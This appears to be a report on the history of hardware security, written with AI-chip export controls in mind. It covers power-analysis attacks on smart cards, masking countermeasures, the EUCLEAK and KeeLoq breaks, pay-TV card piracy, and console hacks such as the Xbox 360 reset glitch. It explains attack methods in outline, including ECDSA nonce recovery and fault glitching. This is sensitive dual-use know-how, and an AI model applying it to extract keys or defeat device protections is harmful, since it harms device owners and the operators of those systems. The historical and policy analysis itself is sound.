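The 1999 attack was on DES, an older cipher that uses its key six bits at a time. The attacker makes at most 64 guesses for each of eight six-bit groups, or 512 in total, to find 48 of the key's 56 bits. The attacker can then find the other eight by trying all 256 combinations. Kocher and colleagues did not need to know how the card's maker had written the software. By 1999 they had extracted keys from almost 50 different products.

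The attack can take less time on a faster chip. In 2011 Kocher and colleagues also attacked a programmable chip that leaked less per encryption than the smart card did. The chip encrypted so quickly that they captured 65,536 encryptions in a single recording lasting a few seconds. The whole attack, including the computation, took 125 seconds.

### How many recordings an attacker needs

Attackers now mostly use a variant based on correlation. They predict roughly how much power the chip should use, often by counting the 1s in the intermediate byte, instead of predicting a single bit. For each guess, they calculate the correlation between their predictions and the measurements, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 if they match perfectly. The right guess should give the strongest correlation. Because this method uses all eight bits of the byte, it usually needs fewer traces.

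Mangard (2004), in *Hardware Countermeasures against DPA*, gave an estimate of the number of recordings, *N*, that the attacker needs if the right guess has a true correlation of *ρ*:

*N* ≈ 3 + 8 (*z* / ln((1 + *ρ*)/(1 − *ρ*)))²

The formula comes from a result by the statistician Ronald Fisher. For a correlation *r* measured from *N* samples, ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)) is approximately normally distributed with variance 1/(*N* − 3). The attacker compares the measured correlation for the right guess with that for a wrong guess, whose true correlation is 0. The difference between the two transformed values has twice that variance. Setting the expected difference to *z* standard deviations and solving for *N* gives the formula. With *z* = 3.719, the right guess beats any given wrong one with 99.99% probability.

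The attacker needs about 2,750 recordings if the correlation *ρ* is 0.1, and about 277,000 if it is 0.01. When the correlation is small, the number of recordings needed, *N*, is close to 28/*ρ*², so a defence that cuts the correlation tenfold makes the attacker collect a hundred times as many. In the smart-card experiment with the 5-unit gap, the correlation for the single bit works out at about 0.23. By this estimate, fewer than 500 recordings would have been enough, and the researchers had 4,000.

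### Noise and masking

Card makers can make the signal smaller or the noise larger. Some chips balance their circuits so that a 0 and a 1 use nearly the same power, and others run extra circuits that draw random current. The 1999 paper warned that neither method reduces the leak to zero. Both only raise the number of recordings an attacker needs, and doubling the noise roughly quadruples that number.

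A chip can also shuffle its work, for example by handling the 16 bytes in a new random order each time. The byte the attacker wants then appears at the expected moment in only one of 16 encryptions on average, which cuts the correlation to a sixteenth and multiplies the number of recordings he needs by 256. But if he adds up the readings from all 16 moments, the sum always contains the byte he wants, along with the noise of the other 15. The correlation then falls only to a quarter, and he needs 16 times as many recordings as he would without shuffling. Kocher and colleagues had seen several vulnerable products pass security reviews because the reviewers didn't use this kind of processing.

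Masking is a stronger defence. To process a secret bit *b*, the chip picks a random bit *m* and works with two "shares", *b* ⊕ *m* and *m*, instead of *b* itself. The shares are the same if *b* is 0 and different if *b* is 1. But each share on its own is 1 half the time whatever *b* is, so the averages that ordinary DPA compares are equal.

An attacker can still learn *b* from the two shares together, since they match if *b* is 0 and differ if *b* is 1. He takes the power readings at the two moments when the chip handles the shares, subtracts the average from each, and multiplies the results. The product tends to be positive when *b* is 0 and negative when *b* is 1. This is called a second-order attack. In 1999, before masking was common, Kocher and colleagues had already described attacks that combine several points of a trace.

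An attacker who combines the shares also multiplies their noise. If each share leaks with correlation *ρ*, the product of *d* shares leaks with correlation *ρ* to the power *d*. Each extra share therefore multiplies the number of recordings the attacker needs by about 1/*ρ*², which is 100 when *ρ* is 0.1. The chip's computation grows much more slowly, roughly with the square of the number of shares.

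| Defence | Correlation | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2,750 |
| Twice the noise | 0.05 | 11,000 |
| Shuffling of 16 bytes, attacker adds them up | 0.025 | 44,000 |
| Masking with two shares | 0.01 | 277,000 |
| Masking with three shares | 0.001 | 27.7 million |

These figures follow from Mangard's formula and assume perfect masks. Attacks on this scale do happen. *Computational Aspects of Correlation Power Analysis* (Bottinelli and Bos, 2015) describes sophisticated attacks that process many millions of traces as not uncommon. The programmable chip in the 2011 paper ran 65,536 encryptions in 125 seconds, so 27.7 million would take about 15 hours at that speed.

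A designer can also easily spoil mathematically correct masking through the order in which the chip stores two numbers. If the chip writes *m* into a register that has just held *b* ⊕ *m*, the register changes exactly when *b* is 1. The power used for the change then reveals *b*, and the attacker can use ordinary DPA again.

### Fresh keys

A designer can also limit how many traces an attacker gets for one key. A lecture by Nagpal (2024) describes a scheme in which the chip uses each key for only two encryptions, one for the data and one to generate the next key. The 1999 paper suggested running the key through a hash function, which scrambles it so thoroughly that partial knowledge of the old key is useless against the new one. It also suggested a counter that limits how often the chip uses a key.

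Changing keys helps against an attacker who needs thousands of traces, but some attackers need very few. In a template attack, the attacker practises on a second device of the same model, whose keys he can set, and builds templates, which are statistical profiles of its power use for each value of the data. He then compares the target's traces with these templates. Kocher and colleagues could find the DES keys of most 1990s smart cards this way with fewer than 15 traces. Limiting key use in the target doesn't restrict most of the attacker's work, because he does it on a device he owns.

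Both ends of a link must also change their keys in step, which is difficult when a message gets lost. And some keys have to last, such as one that proves a device's identity, which is useful because others already know the matching public key.

### Licences and certificates

Cryptography Research, which had published the attack, patented many of these countermeasures and sold licences to the big smart-card chip makers. Rambus bought the firm in 2011 for about $340 million. By then, a maker of bank cards or passports could hardly ignore DPA, because its customers required certificates.

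The main certification scheme is Common Criteria. An accredited laboratory attacks the product, and a public body certifies the result. The top level of vulnerability testing assumes a highly capable attacker. The laboratory sees the source code and design documents, which a real attacker usually doesn't have, and it may test the chip with some countermeasures turned off. In 1999, Kocher and colleagues recommended turning off timing countermeasures during review, so that a reviewer wouldn't mistake a nuisance to attackers for real protection.

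Testing can prove that a chip leaks, but a chip that passes may still leak. Evaluators try the attacks they know for as long as the budget allows, and a pass means that they didn't find a practical attack.

### Garage doors and travel cards

Outside banking, many manufacturers did little about DPA. KeeLoq, for example, is a system for remote controls that open garages and cars. Each remote has its own secret key and sends a different code at every press, so a thief can't record a code and replay it. In 2008 Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues applied DPA to commercial KeeLoq products (*On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*). With about ten power traces from a remote, they could recover its key and clone the remote.

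They did more damage by attacking the receiver. In many KeeLoq systems the receiver contains a manufacturer key, from which it calculates the keys of individual remotes. Once Eisenbarth and colleagues had the manufacturer key, they could clone a remote from a distance, without measuring its power, after intercepting at most two of its messages. This was a class break, because a specialist had to extract the key only once per manufacturer, and a thief with the key then needed only a radio receiver and some software.

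The attack took about two years to develop, according to *KeeLoq and Side-Channel Analysis* (Paar, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2009), though it looks almost straightforward in hindsight. In a talk at the end of 2008, Eisenbarth and Kasper complained that many consumer products still had no protection against side channels more than ten years after the problem became well known. They also cautioned that they had seen no evidence in their own work that criminals were using such attacks.

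The Mifare DESFire MF3ICD40 was a contactless card for public transport and building access. It used triple DES, a cipher with no practical mathematical weakness. In 2011 David Oswald and Christof Paar of Ruhr University Bochum recovered its full 112-bit key from about 250,000 traces, which took about seven hours with roughly $3,000 of equipment. By Mangard's formula, that many traces corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01, so the card was much harder to attack than an unprotected one, but the attack was still quick enough to be practical for someone who wanted to rewrite the balance on their own card. The manufacturer, NXP, already had a newer version with better protection and withdrew the old one. If a transport operator used the same key in every card, extracting it from one card could have compromised the whole system.

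### EUCLEAK

The certified chips in bank cards, passports and security keys have done much better, but in 2021 the French firm NinjaLab extracted a cryptographic key from Google's Titan security key, a small device people use to log in to websites. The attack on its NXP chip took about ten hours with the device. In 2024 the same firm found a worse problem in Infineon chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that a few minutes of measurements were enough to clone a YubiKey 5, the most widespread device of this kind.

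EUCLEAK attacks ECDSA, a common digital signature scheme. For every signature the chip picks a fresh secret number *k*, the nonce. The second half of the signature is *s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*, where *h* is a digest of the message, *r* is the first half of the signature, *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Rearranging gives

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*ks* − *h*) mod *n*

Everything on the right-hand side except the nonce *k* is public, so an attacker who learns the nonce of a single signature can compute the private key. Using a fresh nonce for each signature therefore doesn't give the protection that using fresh encryption keys does.

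Infineon's software calculated *k*⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, which is a series of divisions. The time these divisions take depends on the numbers, and Roche could see the differences in the chip's electromagnetic radiation. Infineon had foreseen a leak like this and multiplied the nonce *k* by a random mask before the calculation. But *EUCLEAK*, a later set of slides by Roche, explains that the mask had only 32 bits. An attacker who reconstructs the masked nonce therefore has only about 4.3 billion possible masks to search, which a computer can do.

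Roche worked on this for two years with long breaks, and at one point gave up. He couldn't choose the keys inside a YubiKey, so he first studied an open smart card with a similar Infineon chip, on which he could load his own keys. His basic equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. He used a more expensive oscilloscope for the YubiKey but was confident the cheaper one would have worked. After the measurements, the computation took 24 hours, and he thought better programming could bring it below one hour.

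According to Roche, the flaw had been in Infineon's library for more than 14 years, and the chips had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the two highest levels of vulnerability testing. The evaluators had the source code, which Roche did not. As far as he knew, nobody had ever attacked this form of the algorithm through a side channel, and some programmers had adopted it elsewhere because they thought it was safe. That explains how the laboratories missed the leak. But repeated certification adds less assurance than 80 certificates might suggest, because laboratories that rely on the same list of known attacks can all miss the same flaw.

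Infineon fixed the flaw by making the mask as long as the numbers in the calculation, and it had a working patch by July 2024. Yubico had switched new devices to its own software in May. Neither change helped YubiKeys already sold, because their software can't be updated. Roche expected most other affected chips to stay vulnerable until their owners replaced them. The other affected chips include Infineon's trusted platform modules, which PCs use for attestation.

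EUCLEAK is still a laboratory attack. The attacker needs physical access to the YubiKey, has to open its plastic case, and must take a separate set of measurements for each key. To return the device unnoticed, he also has to repackage it. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports an official severity score of 4.9 out of 10, a medium risk. Roche advised people to go on using their YubiKeys, which still protect them against fake login pages. Interest in the attack has spread beyond the original laboratory. At the end of 2024 somebody asked the security firm NCC Group to replicate it, and Kondziela (2025) described that project in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

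### Why bank cards can tolerate a break

DPA has become harder to use against certified chips. In 1998 every card that Kocher tried was vulnerable, but by 2024 breaking a YubiKey took a specialist with years of experience a long project. Most of that effort goes into finding the attack, though, and repeating it can be easy. Products without countermeasures remained easy to attack throughout, as did systems like KeeLoq that kept a shared key in equipment anyone could buy.

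Bank cards use certified chips, but banks don't depend on the chip alone. Each card has its own keys, which the bank derives from a master key kept in its own computers, so no card or shop terminal has to contain the master key. A criminal who spends a day extracting one card's keys can clone only that card. The clone can be used up to the card's limit until the bank or the customer notices, and the bank can then block the card. If a thief with Roche's €10,000 of equipment got €200 from each card, he would have to borrow, open and return 50 cards just to pay for the equipment, which he wouldn't need if he simply stole the cards.

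Online checks help detect cloned cards because a card counts its transactions and includes the count in its messages to the bank. If the original and a clone are both in use, their counts soon conflict. Login devices have a similar counter. Roche explains that a website can lock the account when the count fails to increase, so a clone may work only until the rightful owner next logs in.

This works well when the customer is on the bank's side and wants to report a theft. The owner of a smuggled AI chip would have no reason to report anything. He could also spend much more on attacking each device, since one chip is worth about $36,000 to $50,000, according to a smuggling estimate that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites.

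## How did pay-TV smart cards fall, and how did operators recover?

Pay-TV is a closer precedent for AI chips than banking because the person with a pirate card has usually paid for it and wants it to keep working, so the operator, unlike a bank, hears no complaint when a card is cloned. Pay-TV has attracted organised, profit-seeking attackers since the early 1990s, and a long lawsuit put some of their methods on the public record.

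### How a card unscrambles a broadcast

VideoCrypt, the system that British Sky Broadcasting (Sky) used in the 1990s, scrambled the picture by cutting each line in two and swapping the pieces. The line 0123456789, for example, might be broadcast as 4567890123. Each line could be cut at any of 256 points, and the viewer's decoder needed the right one for every line.

Kuhn (1996) explained in *Some technical details about Videocrypt* how the decoder got the cut points. Sky sent 32-byte messages in lines of the signal that don't appear on the screen. About every 2.5 seconds, the decoder sent one of these messages to the smart card, which ran it through a secret formula and returned a 60-bit number called a control word. The decoder used the control word to generate the cut points for the next 2.5 seconds. Sky's own equipment ran the same formula on the same message, so both ends had the same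 cut points.

The messages also carried commands for individual cards, such as to turn on the film channels or to shut off a subscriber who had stopped paying. But a satellite broadcast goes only one way, so the card can't send anything back. A counterfeit that calculates the right control words and ignores the commands gives its owner every channel, and the operator doesn't know it exists. A spokesman for the American broadcaster DirecTV admitted to the Los Angeles Business Journal that the company had no way to tell whether a viewer was using a hacked card.

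Each message ended with a short signature so that the card could reject forged commands. The signature was a by-product of the same secret formula, not a public-key signature, so a pirate who had the formula could also sign commands and reactivate a genuine card that Sky had shut off.

### Sky's cards

In early 1993 somebody obtained the formulas of Sky and several other VideoCrypt channels. Kuhn didn't know whether an employee of the manufacturer had leaked them or an outsider had read them out of a chip. Most of the channels used the same formula, each with its own 32-byte table of keys. Pirates programmed the formulas into cheap microcontrollers on small circuit boards, which became known as clone cards.

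The clones left out much of the genuine card's software, so Sky broadcast odd messages that a genuine card handled correctly and a clone got wrong. The industry calls such a broadcast an electronic countermeasure. The pirates found and corrected the error in their clones fairly easily each time.

Replacing the cards worked better. Sky sent subscribers a new card, the 09 series, in spring 1994 and switched to a new formula on 18 May, when every clone stopped working. The month code in Sky's messages jumped from May to August that day, which may mean Sky brought forward a switch planned for August. According to Kuhn, the pirates took a long time to get the new formula. They evidently had it by 1995, because Sky was broadcasting countermeasures against clones again that year. Sky moved to the 10 series on 31 October 1995. The 09 formula had been in use for about 17 months and was secret for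 only part of that time.

The 09 card could also run small commands hidden in the broadcast. These commands jumped into deliberately confusing code that a clone with a different processor could hardly imitate. Kuhn judged in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems* that such tricks held pirates up for only a few days. The 10 card had a custom chip beside its processor. Pirates did not have to copy the custom chip, because they could connect their own processor to the custom chip in a genuine card. One such device, presumably to stop rival pirates from copying it, used the DS5002FP, the encrypted security processor that Kuhn broke in a student laboratory.

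New cards could not fix faults in the decoders. All VideoCrypt cards produced the same control words for the same channel, so one subscriber could record the control words for an episode of *Star Trek* and publish them on a web page. Other people recorded the scrambled programme and played it back through a decoder, with a PC supplying the control words in place of the card. Kuhn called this common practice. The decoder was supposed to check that a card was genuine, but the first models skipped the check, and a pirate card could pass it by replaying a recorded exchange. Some people reprogrammed the decoder to do the card's work. These weaknesses lasted until Sky ended its VideoCrypt broadcasts on 1 October 2001 and relied on the digital system VideoGuard, according to a note at the top of Kuhn's *Frequently Answered Questions (FAQ) about Season7* (2000).

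NDS, the News Corporation company that designed Sky's cards, also hired a former hacker, by his own account in TheSixthAxis' *PS3 OtherOS* (2010). He recalled that NDS had tracked him down and hired him to improve the next card, which cost £21 million to redesign and distribute. He said that nobody had publicly reverse engineered the card, and that NDS had sent out patches by satellite for several flaws he found before anyone else could use them. This is one man's recollection, and the article cites no documents for the £21 million.

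### DirecTV and Black Sunday

DirecTV launched in the United States in 1994, with cards from NDS. Its H card came with receivers sold from late 1996 to early 1999. The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards* reported in January 2001 that hacked cards had been giving pirates free channels for four years, which suggests that the H card was hacked within a few months of its release at most. Much of the hacking research was done in Canada, where it was well funded. DirecTV had no licence to operate there, and selling hacked cards was not a crime. A foreign data centre with smuggled AI chips would be similarly out of reach of American law.

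Selling pirate pay-TV cards was lucrative. In 1999 US customs agents posing as pirates sold 3,195 cards to dealers and 382 to individuals for more than $516,000, according to the US Department of Justice. DirecTV then shut the cards off. The agents took in about $144 a card on average, and a card cost $325 to $425 on the black market, so dealers could expect a healthy profit. Kuhn concluded from pay-TV piracy that pirates will reverse engineer any security chip within weeks if they see a million dollars' profit in it. At black-market prices, about 3,000 cards would bring in a million dollars in revenue.

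The pirates mostly used genuine H cards with altered software, and DirecTV could reprogram genuine cards by satellite. In the 1990s it broadcast a program that searched each card for pirate code and damaged the software of any card that contained it. The pirates responded by making their cards read-only. So DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to every H card and simultaneously reprogrammed the receivers to reject cards that lacked them. Owners of read-only cards had to add the bytes by hand or make the card writable again.

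DirecTV did this 63 times, finishing in November 2000. By then the pirates had worked out that the bytes were pieces of a program, and that the finished program would let DirecTV disable their cards on command. DirecTV gave the command on 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, and pirates called the day Black Sunday. According to an analysis on a hacking site, the command wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that accepts data only once, so nobody could remove it.

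The Register put the number of disabled cards in the thousands, and the Los Angeles Business Journal put it in the hundreds of thousands. A DirecTV spokesman told Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* that the attack was "by far our most successful effort". But dozens of websites were soon selling workarounds, Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported, and the attack had not affected pirates who used a PC to imitate a card. Hacked versions of the next card, the HU, were already appearing on the grey market. If the HU card was introduced when the H card stopped shipping, it had lasted nearly two years before being hacked, far longer than the "weeks" in Kuhn's rule.

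In April 2002 DirecTV began mailing its fourth generation of cards. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* puts the swap at more than 15 million cards for more than 10 million customers over six months. DirecTV's marketing department helped design a mailing that customers couldn't ignore, and the company adjusted some of the swap procedures after holding focus groups. Customers had three weeks to activate a card after it arrived, according to Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002). DirecTV also planned to bring card design in-house so that it could start on a new card without first negotiating with a supplier.

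DirecTV also went to court. SpaceDaily reported in 2001 on police raids and on court orders that closed pirate websites. Stanford CIS (2007), whose law clinic worked on the opposing side, described a campaign against hundreds of thousands of people whom DirecTV accused of piracy simply because they had bought smart-card equipment. A federal appeals court limited the damages DirecTV could claim. Lawsuits could frighten customers and close shops, but the technical method still circulated.

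### EchoStar v. NDS

EchoStar, later called Dish Network, was DirecTV's main competitor and got its cards from NagraStar, a joint venture with the Swiss security company Kudelski. In 2003 EchoStar sued NDS, alleging that NDS had broken EchoStar's cards and given the method to pirates.

The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California summarised the hacking of EchoStar's cards in *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008). NDS suffered heavy piracy of its own cards in the late 1990s and hired Christopher Tarnovsky, who later broke the Infineon security chip, to fight it. Two other NDS employees, David Mordinson and Zvi Shkedy, reverse engineered an EchoStar card and listed its weaknesses in the Headend Report. In November 2000 Tarnovsky saw claims online that a reprogrammed DirecTV card could receive EchoStar's channels, and he tested the claims in front of his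 supervisor. The following month an unknown person posted a method for reverse engineering EchoStar's card online. EchoStar spent $94.6 million replacing all its cards of that type.

EchoStar sought about $185 million in actual damages and lost profits, $823 million of NDS's gains, and up to $1 billion in statutory damages. After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the internet posting, but that Tarnovsky's test had illegally intercepted EchoStar's signal. It awarded EchoStar $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages. Both companies claimed vindication. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), ruled that NDS had won for practical purposes. The district court's *Amended Final Judgment* of 2012 gave EchoStar $1,922 and required it to pay $17.9 million for NDS's lawyers.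 Together, the two sides had asked for almost $40 million in legal fees, more than two-fifths of what the new cards had cost.

The testimony showed how professional the attackers were. An engineer from Haifa said he belonged to a "Black Hat" squad at NDS that hacked the cards of Dish and other competitors to see how they worked, according to Next TV's *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up*. According to ABA Journal's *Testimony*, Tarnovsky said his first $20,000 came in cash hidden inside electronic devices. Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty* adds that NDS paid him through a News Corporation publisher to hide his identity from pirates who might want to kill him. NagraStar was paying a Canadian pirate to set up an anti-piracy laboratory. The judge wrote in the district court's *Permanent Injunction* that both sides had admitted to tests like Tarnovsky's and indicated that such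 testing was "pervasive" in the industry.

The Headend Report took only two named engineers, though a large company backed them. It predates the internet posting, so a professional team had broken EchoStar's card before the method became public. Others may have broken it even earlier, since NDS's lawyers told the jury that descriptions of a "back door" in EchoStar's system were online by 1998. The card was therefore secure for less time than the date of the public posting suggests.

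NDS blamed the piracy on Kudelski, accusing it of spending too little on research. NDS said it had itself invested "hundreds of millions of dollars" to reach a record of "zero piracy", according to Advanced Television's *NDS v Nagrastar, nominal damages*. NDS was speaking to the press just after a trial, but the 2002 card swap does seem to have helped DirecTV more than the earlier ones.

### Sharing control words

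By this time pirates had an easier method that left the card intact. Every viewer of a channel needs the same control word at the same moment, so a pirate with one paid subscription can send out the control words from his card, and other people's receivers can use them without a card. This takes very little data. VideoCrypt used 60 bits every 2.5 seconds, or 24 bits a second.

In the 1990s Kuhn described live sharing as a proposal nobody had carried out. Rambus' *Robust security against control word sharing* (2015) explains that pirates first used computer modems and that the internet then made sharing possible on a large scale. The consultancy Farncombe partly blamed the European digital television standard, which gives all operators a common scrambling method so that different makes of card can unlock the same broadcast. Farncombe argued that fast home internet had turned this into a liability.

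Replacing the card doesn't help, because the pirate is a subscriber and gets the new card in the post. The operator has to find the card that is feeding the network and shut it off. Kuhn thought an operator might hide a mark in the data to identify the card, but pirates could compare files from several cards to remove it. Remote rental of an exported GPU creates a similar problem, because the chip itself can pass every check.

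Operators responded by pairing each card with one receiver. The card encrypts the control word with a key that only that receiver shares, so a copy intercepted between the two is useless to other receivers. This puts a valuable secret inside the receiver, and by 2015 attackers could extract both pairing keys and control words from receiver chips, according to Rambus, which sells security hardware for such chips. Nagra (2016), which sells smart-card systems, replied in effect that such systems had evolved to combat sharing effectively. Pirates have since moved on to illegal streaming, which Via Satellite's *Broadcast Cybersecurity Moves Beyond the Smart-Card-Hack Age* names as the next growing threat. A pirate who streams the unscrambled programme does not need to send out keys.

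A card can survive for years without being especially strong if pirates have easier methods. At the end of 2016 Chris Gerlinsky, a Canadian hacker, told a conference how he had single-handedly cracked a cable and satellite system that his host said had gone uncracked since the late 1990s, one of the longest survival times in pay-TV.

### What replacement cost, and why it worked

Replacing cards cost operators little per customer. EchoStar's $94.6 million paid for more than 9 million cards, according to Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008), which works out to roughly $10 each. DirecTV said that a card cost under $10 and that the whole 2002 swap would cost "several tens of millions of dollars". Even a $90 million swap would have cost no more than $9 per customer. DirecTV had changed its cards only three times in eight years.

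Piracy was expensive for EchoStar, but it didn't threaten the business. The company treated card replacement as a routine expense. From 1996 to 2002 it built up a reserve for replacing cards that piracy had made obsolete, according to Multichannel News' *EchoStar Holds 4Q Nos. Due to SEC Talks*. The financial regulator objected only to the part of the reserve that covered cards in leased receivers. EchoStar had 9.45 million customers at the time and had just gained 340,000 in a quarter. It later claimed $185 million in actual damages and lost profits, or about $20 per customer, and as the plaintiff it had no reason to understate the figure.

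Kuhn also outlined a way to avoid replacing every card. The operator makes 300 keys, arranged in 10 rows of 30, and gives each card one key from every row. A card can receive new secrets as long as the pirates lack at least one of its 10 keys. If they extract the keys from 20 cards, the chance that they have any given key is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. The chance that they have all 10 keys on another customer's card is 0.49¹⁰, or about 0.08%. An operator with 10 million customers would have to replace only about 8,000 cards.

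Replacing the cards depended on several features of the business. The secret was in a cheap card, so the operator could change it without replacing the expensive receiver. The operator had its paying customers' addresses and could send them new cards, which they had to install to keep their channels. Pirates had to advertise, so the operator could buy their products and study them. The operator could also tolerate some theft, because people who had watched for free were left with nothing once the old cards stopped working.

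The operator also had to act, and EchoStar didn't swap its cards until years after the internet posting. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* dates the swap to 2003, while a Next TV report from earlier in the trial dates it to 2004 and 2005. NDS's lawyer told the jury that EchoStar's chief executive thought the hardware should "last forever".

Most of the controls proposed for AI chips lack these advantages. The secret is inside a GPU that costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a smuggler would not install a replacement that locked him out. A television decoder is useless without a continuing broadcast, but a GPU keeps working without anything further from its maker. Offline licensing would change that by requiring the owner to keep obtaining new licences.

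## How long did game consoles last, and what broke them?

A pay-TV operator can recover from a break by posting customers new smart cards, but a console's secrets are inside its main chips, which the maker can't replace for every customer. The maker can still send out software updates and correct the hardware in consoles it hasn't built yet. Harrison and colleagues explain that makers do this because they sell consoles below cost and earn the money back through royalties on games, so piracy reduces their income, and because cheating drives away people who pay to play online.

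Many people who hack consoles want to run homebrew, programs that hobbyists write without the console maker's approval. A hack that allows this, called a jailbreak, often lets people play copied games too.

### Time to the first hack

In December 2007 the programmer Michael Steil showed a hacker conference a table of locked devices and how long each had lasted. The hacking group fail0verflow reused the table in a talk on the PlayStation 3 (PS3), *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). These are the rows for consoles, with the PS3 figure that Steil (2010) added in *Playstation 3 Hacking*.

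| Console | Year | Protection | Time to first hack | Hackers' aim, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameCube | 2001 | Encrypted start-up | 12 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | Encrypted and signed start-up, signed programs | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| DS | 2004 | Signed and encrypted programs | 6 months | Homebrew |
| PSP | 2004 | Signed start-up and programs | 2 months | Homebrew |
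| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, encrypted memory, hypervisor, fuses | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Wii | 2006 | Encrypted start-up | 1 month | Linux |
| PS3 | 2006 | Encrypted and signed start-up and programs, hypervisor, fuses, isolated processor core | About 4 years | Piracy, homebrew |

A hypervisor is a layer of software underneath the operating system that limits what the operating system can do. The fuses are tiny links in the chip that an update burns out permanently, so the console won't run older software with known flaws.

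Steil saw a clear link between the quality of a console's protection and how long it lasted, with two exceptions. He thought hackers had neglected the GameCube because the more powerful Xbox came out at the same time, and he had a different explanation for the PS3. That leaves only five consoles, which is very few for a trend. Phones and tablets in the same table fit the trend badly. The first iPhone had signed and encrypted software, much like the DS, but lasted 11 days, and the iPad lasted one day. Steil suspected that newer devices fell faster because more people were trying to hack them. If so, the number of attackers mattered at least as much as the design.

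The times also measure different events. The one month given for the Wii probably refers to hackers running their own code in the mode that plays old GameCube games, since they took control of the Wii itself about a year later. A reader of Steil's article complained that his comparison was like comparing a flaw in a word processor with a takeover of the whole operating system. On the original Xbox, hackers had defeated the first start-up code, which let them get past every later check. On the Xbox 360 and the PS3, they had so far found only flaws that an update could fix.

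### The original Xbox

Microsoft used a PC processor in the Xbox because a custom version with room for secret start-up code would have cost more. It put the 512 bytes of code in the South Bridge, a second chip that handles the drives and controllers. Each time the console started, the South Bridge sent the code unencrypted across the circuit board to the processor. The code contained the key for decrypting the next stage of the start-up software.

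Microsoft knew this was a risk. According to Harrison and colleagues, it assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record, and that nobody with advanced equipment would want to. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known as bunnie, recorded it anyway. In an argument over whether console hacking is expensive, one commenter on Steil's article put the cost of his equipment at under $200. It consisted of a circuit board he had designed, some buffer chips he got as free samples, and a programmable logic board left over from an earlier project. Another commenter remembered expensive university equipment, so $200 is a low estimate, and it leaves out the logic board he already had. Huang had apparently destroyed only one console, by opening its chip out of curiosity, which the attack didn't require.

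After somebody published the start-up code, hackers found that its check on the next stage didn't work. Hackers who had the key could therefore use a modchip to feed the processor altered software that the console accepted as Microsoft's. Microsoft changed the key in later consoles but not the wiring, so hackers could capture the new key in the same way. Microsoft also replaced the faulty check, but the new one was faulty too.

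Some hackers avoided the leaked key because they feared prosecution under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law against breaking copy protection. They found several attacks that didn't need the key. One used a processor pin that dated from much older PCs. If a modchip connected that pin to ground, one bit changed in every memory address the processor requested, and the console started from memory the attacker controlled instead of from the secret code. The law seems to have led these hackers to find more holes than they otherwise might have.

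An Xbox owner usually needed a modchip to get past its protection, though hackers could also overwrite the console's own flash memory. An update couldn't repair the start-up code in consoles already sold.

### The Xbox 360's reset glitch

Microsoft kept the important secrets of the Xbox 360 inside the processor and encrypted the data that went to memory. The first hack that ran homebrew on the console exploited a software flaw in the hypervisor, which the attacker triggered with a doctored saved game for *King Kong*. To avoid loading the game every time, hackers found a way to deliver the same attack through the circuit board. This version relied on the same flaw, so it stopped working once Microsoft fixed it.

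The reset glitch, which became public in 2011, got past the console's start-up checks without relying on a flaw in the hypervisor. During start-up, each stage of software computed a hash, a short digest, of the next stage and compared it with the correct value, getting zero if the two matched. Altered software would normally give another result, and the console would stop. A modchip sent a pulse down the processor's reset line at the moment of the comparison. The pulse was too short to restart the console, but it left a zero in place of the result, so the console ran the attacker's software.

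The modchip timed its action to the comparison using diagnostic pins that signalled each step of the start-up. The processor ran too fast for the modchip to hit the right moment reliably, so the modchip had to slow it down. On early consoles, it did this by switching on a signal, exposed on the circuit board, that made the processor run at the much lower speed of its external clock.

Microsoft removed that signal from later boards. Hackers then discovered that the modchip could slow the processor by sending commands to another chip, which set the processor's clock speed. Microsoft moved that chip's functions into the South Bridge and removed the tracks that led from the diagnostic pins, but hackers got around both changes.

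These measures made the glitch harder to aim but left the comparison as vulnerable as before. In the last revision of the board, Microsoft changed the comparison itself, adding random delays and repeating the checks. It also filtered the reset line inside the processor and turned off the diagnostic signals at their source. Harrison and colleagues report that this revision is widely considered secure against physical attack. But it protected only the last Xbox 360s that Microsoft built, and most people who wanted a hackable one could buy an older console.

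Each buyer had to solder a modchip into the console or pay somebody to do it.

### The disc drive

Pirates did not need the reset glitch to run copied games. The Xbox 360 relied on its disc drive to tell an original disc from a copy, and by 2006 hackers had altered the drive's software so that it reported copies as originals. The processor still ran only signed software, but a copied game keeps the original's valid signature.

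To stop attackers from just plugging in a modified drive, Microsoft had the drive and the processor encrypt their exchange with a key that was different in every console. But one early drive kept its key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and did not check its own software. Hackers read out the key, loaded altered software into a drive, and gave it the original drive's key so that the processor would accept it.

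The next drive encrypted its key and software, but it had a manufacturing mode that let anyone reprogram it. An attacker could enter this mode with a special disc or by connecting a few pins. Attackers could get the keys from some later drives by cutting the power while the tray was half open. Microsoft then wired the drive's memory chip, inside its package, so that nobody could write to it. Hackers worked out where the wire was and drilled into the package to cut it.

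Microsoft eventually released a drive that checked its software with cryptography and did not leak its key. The drive's security also depended on the improvements to the processor, because a hacker who took over the processor with the reset glitch could read the drive key there.

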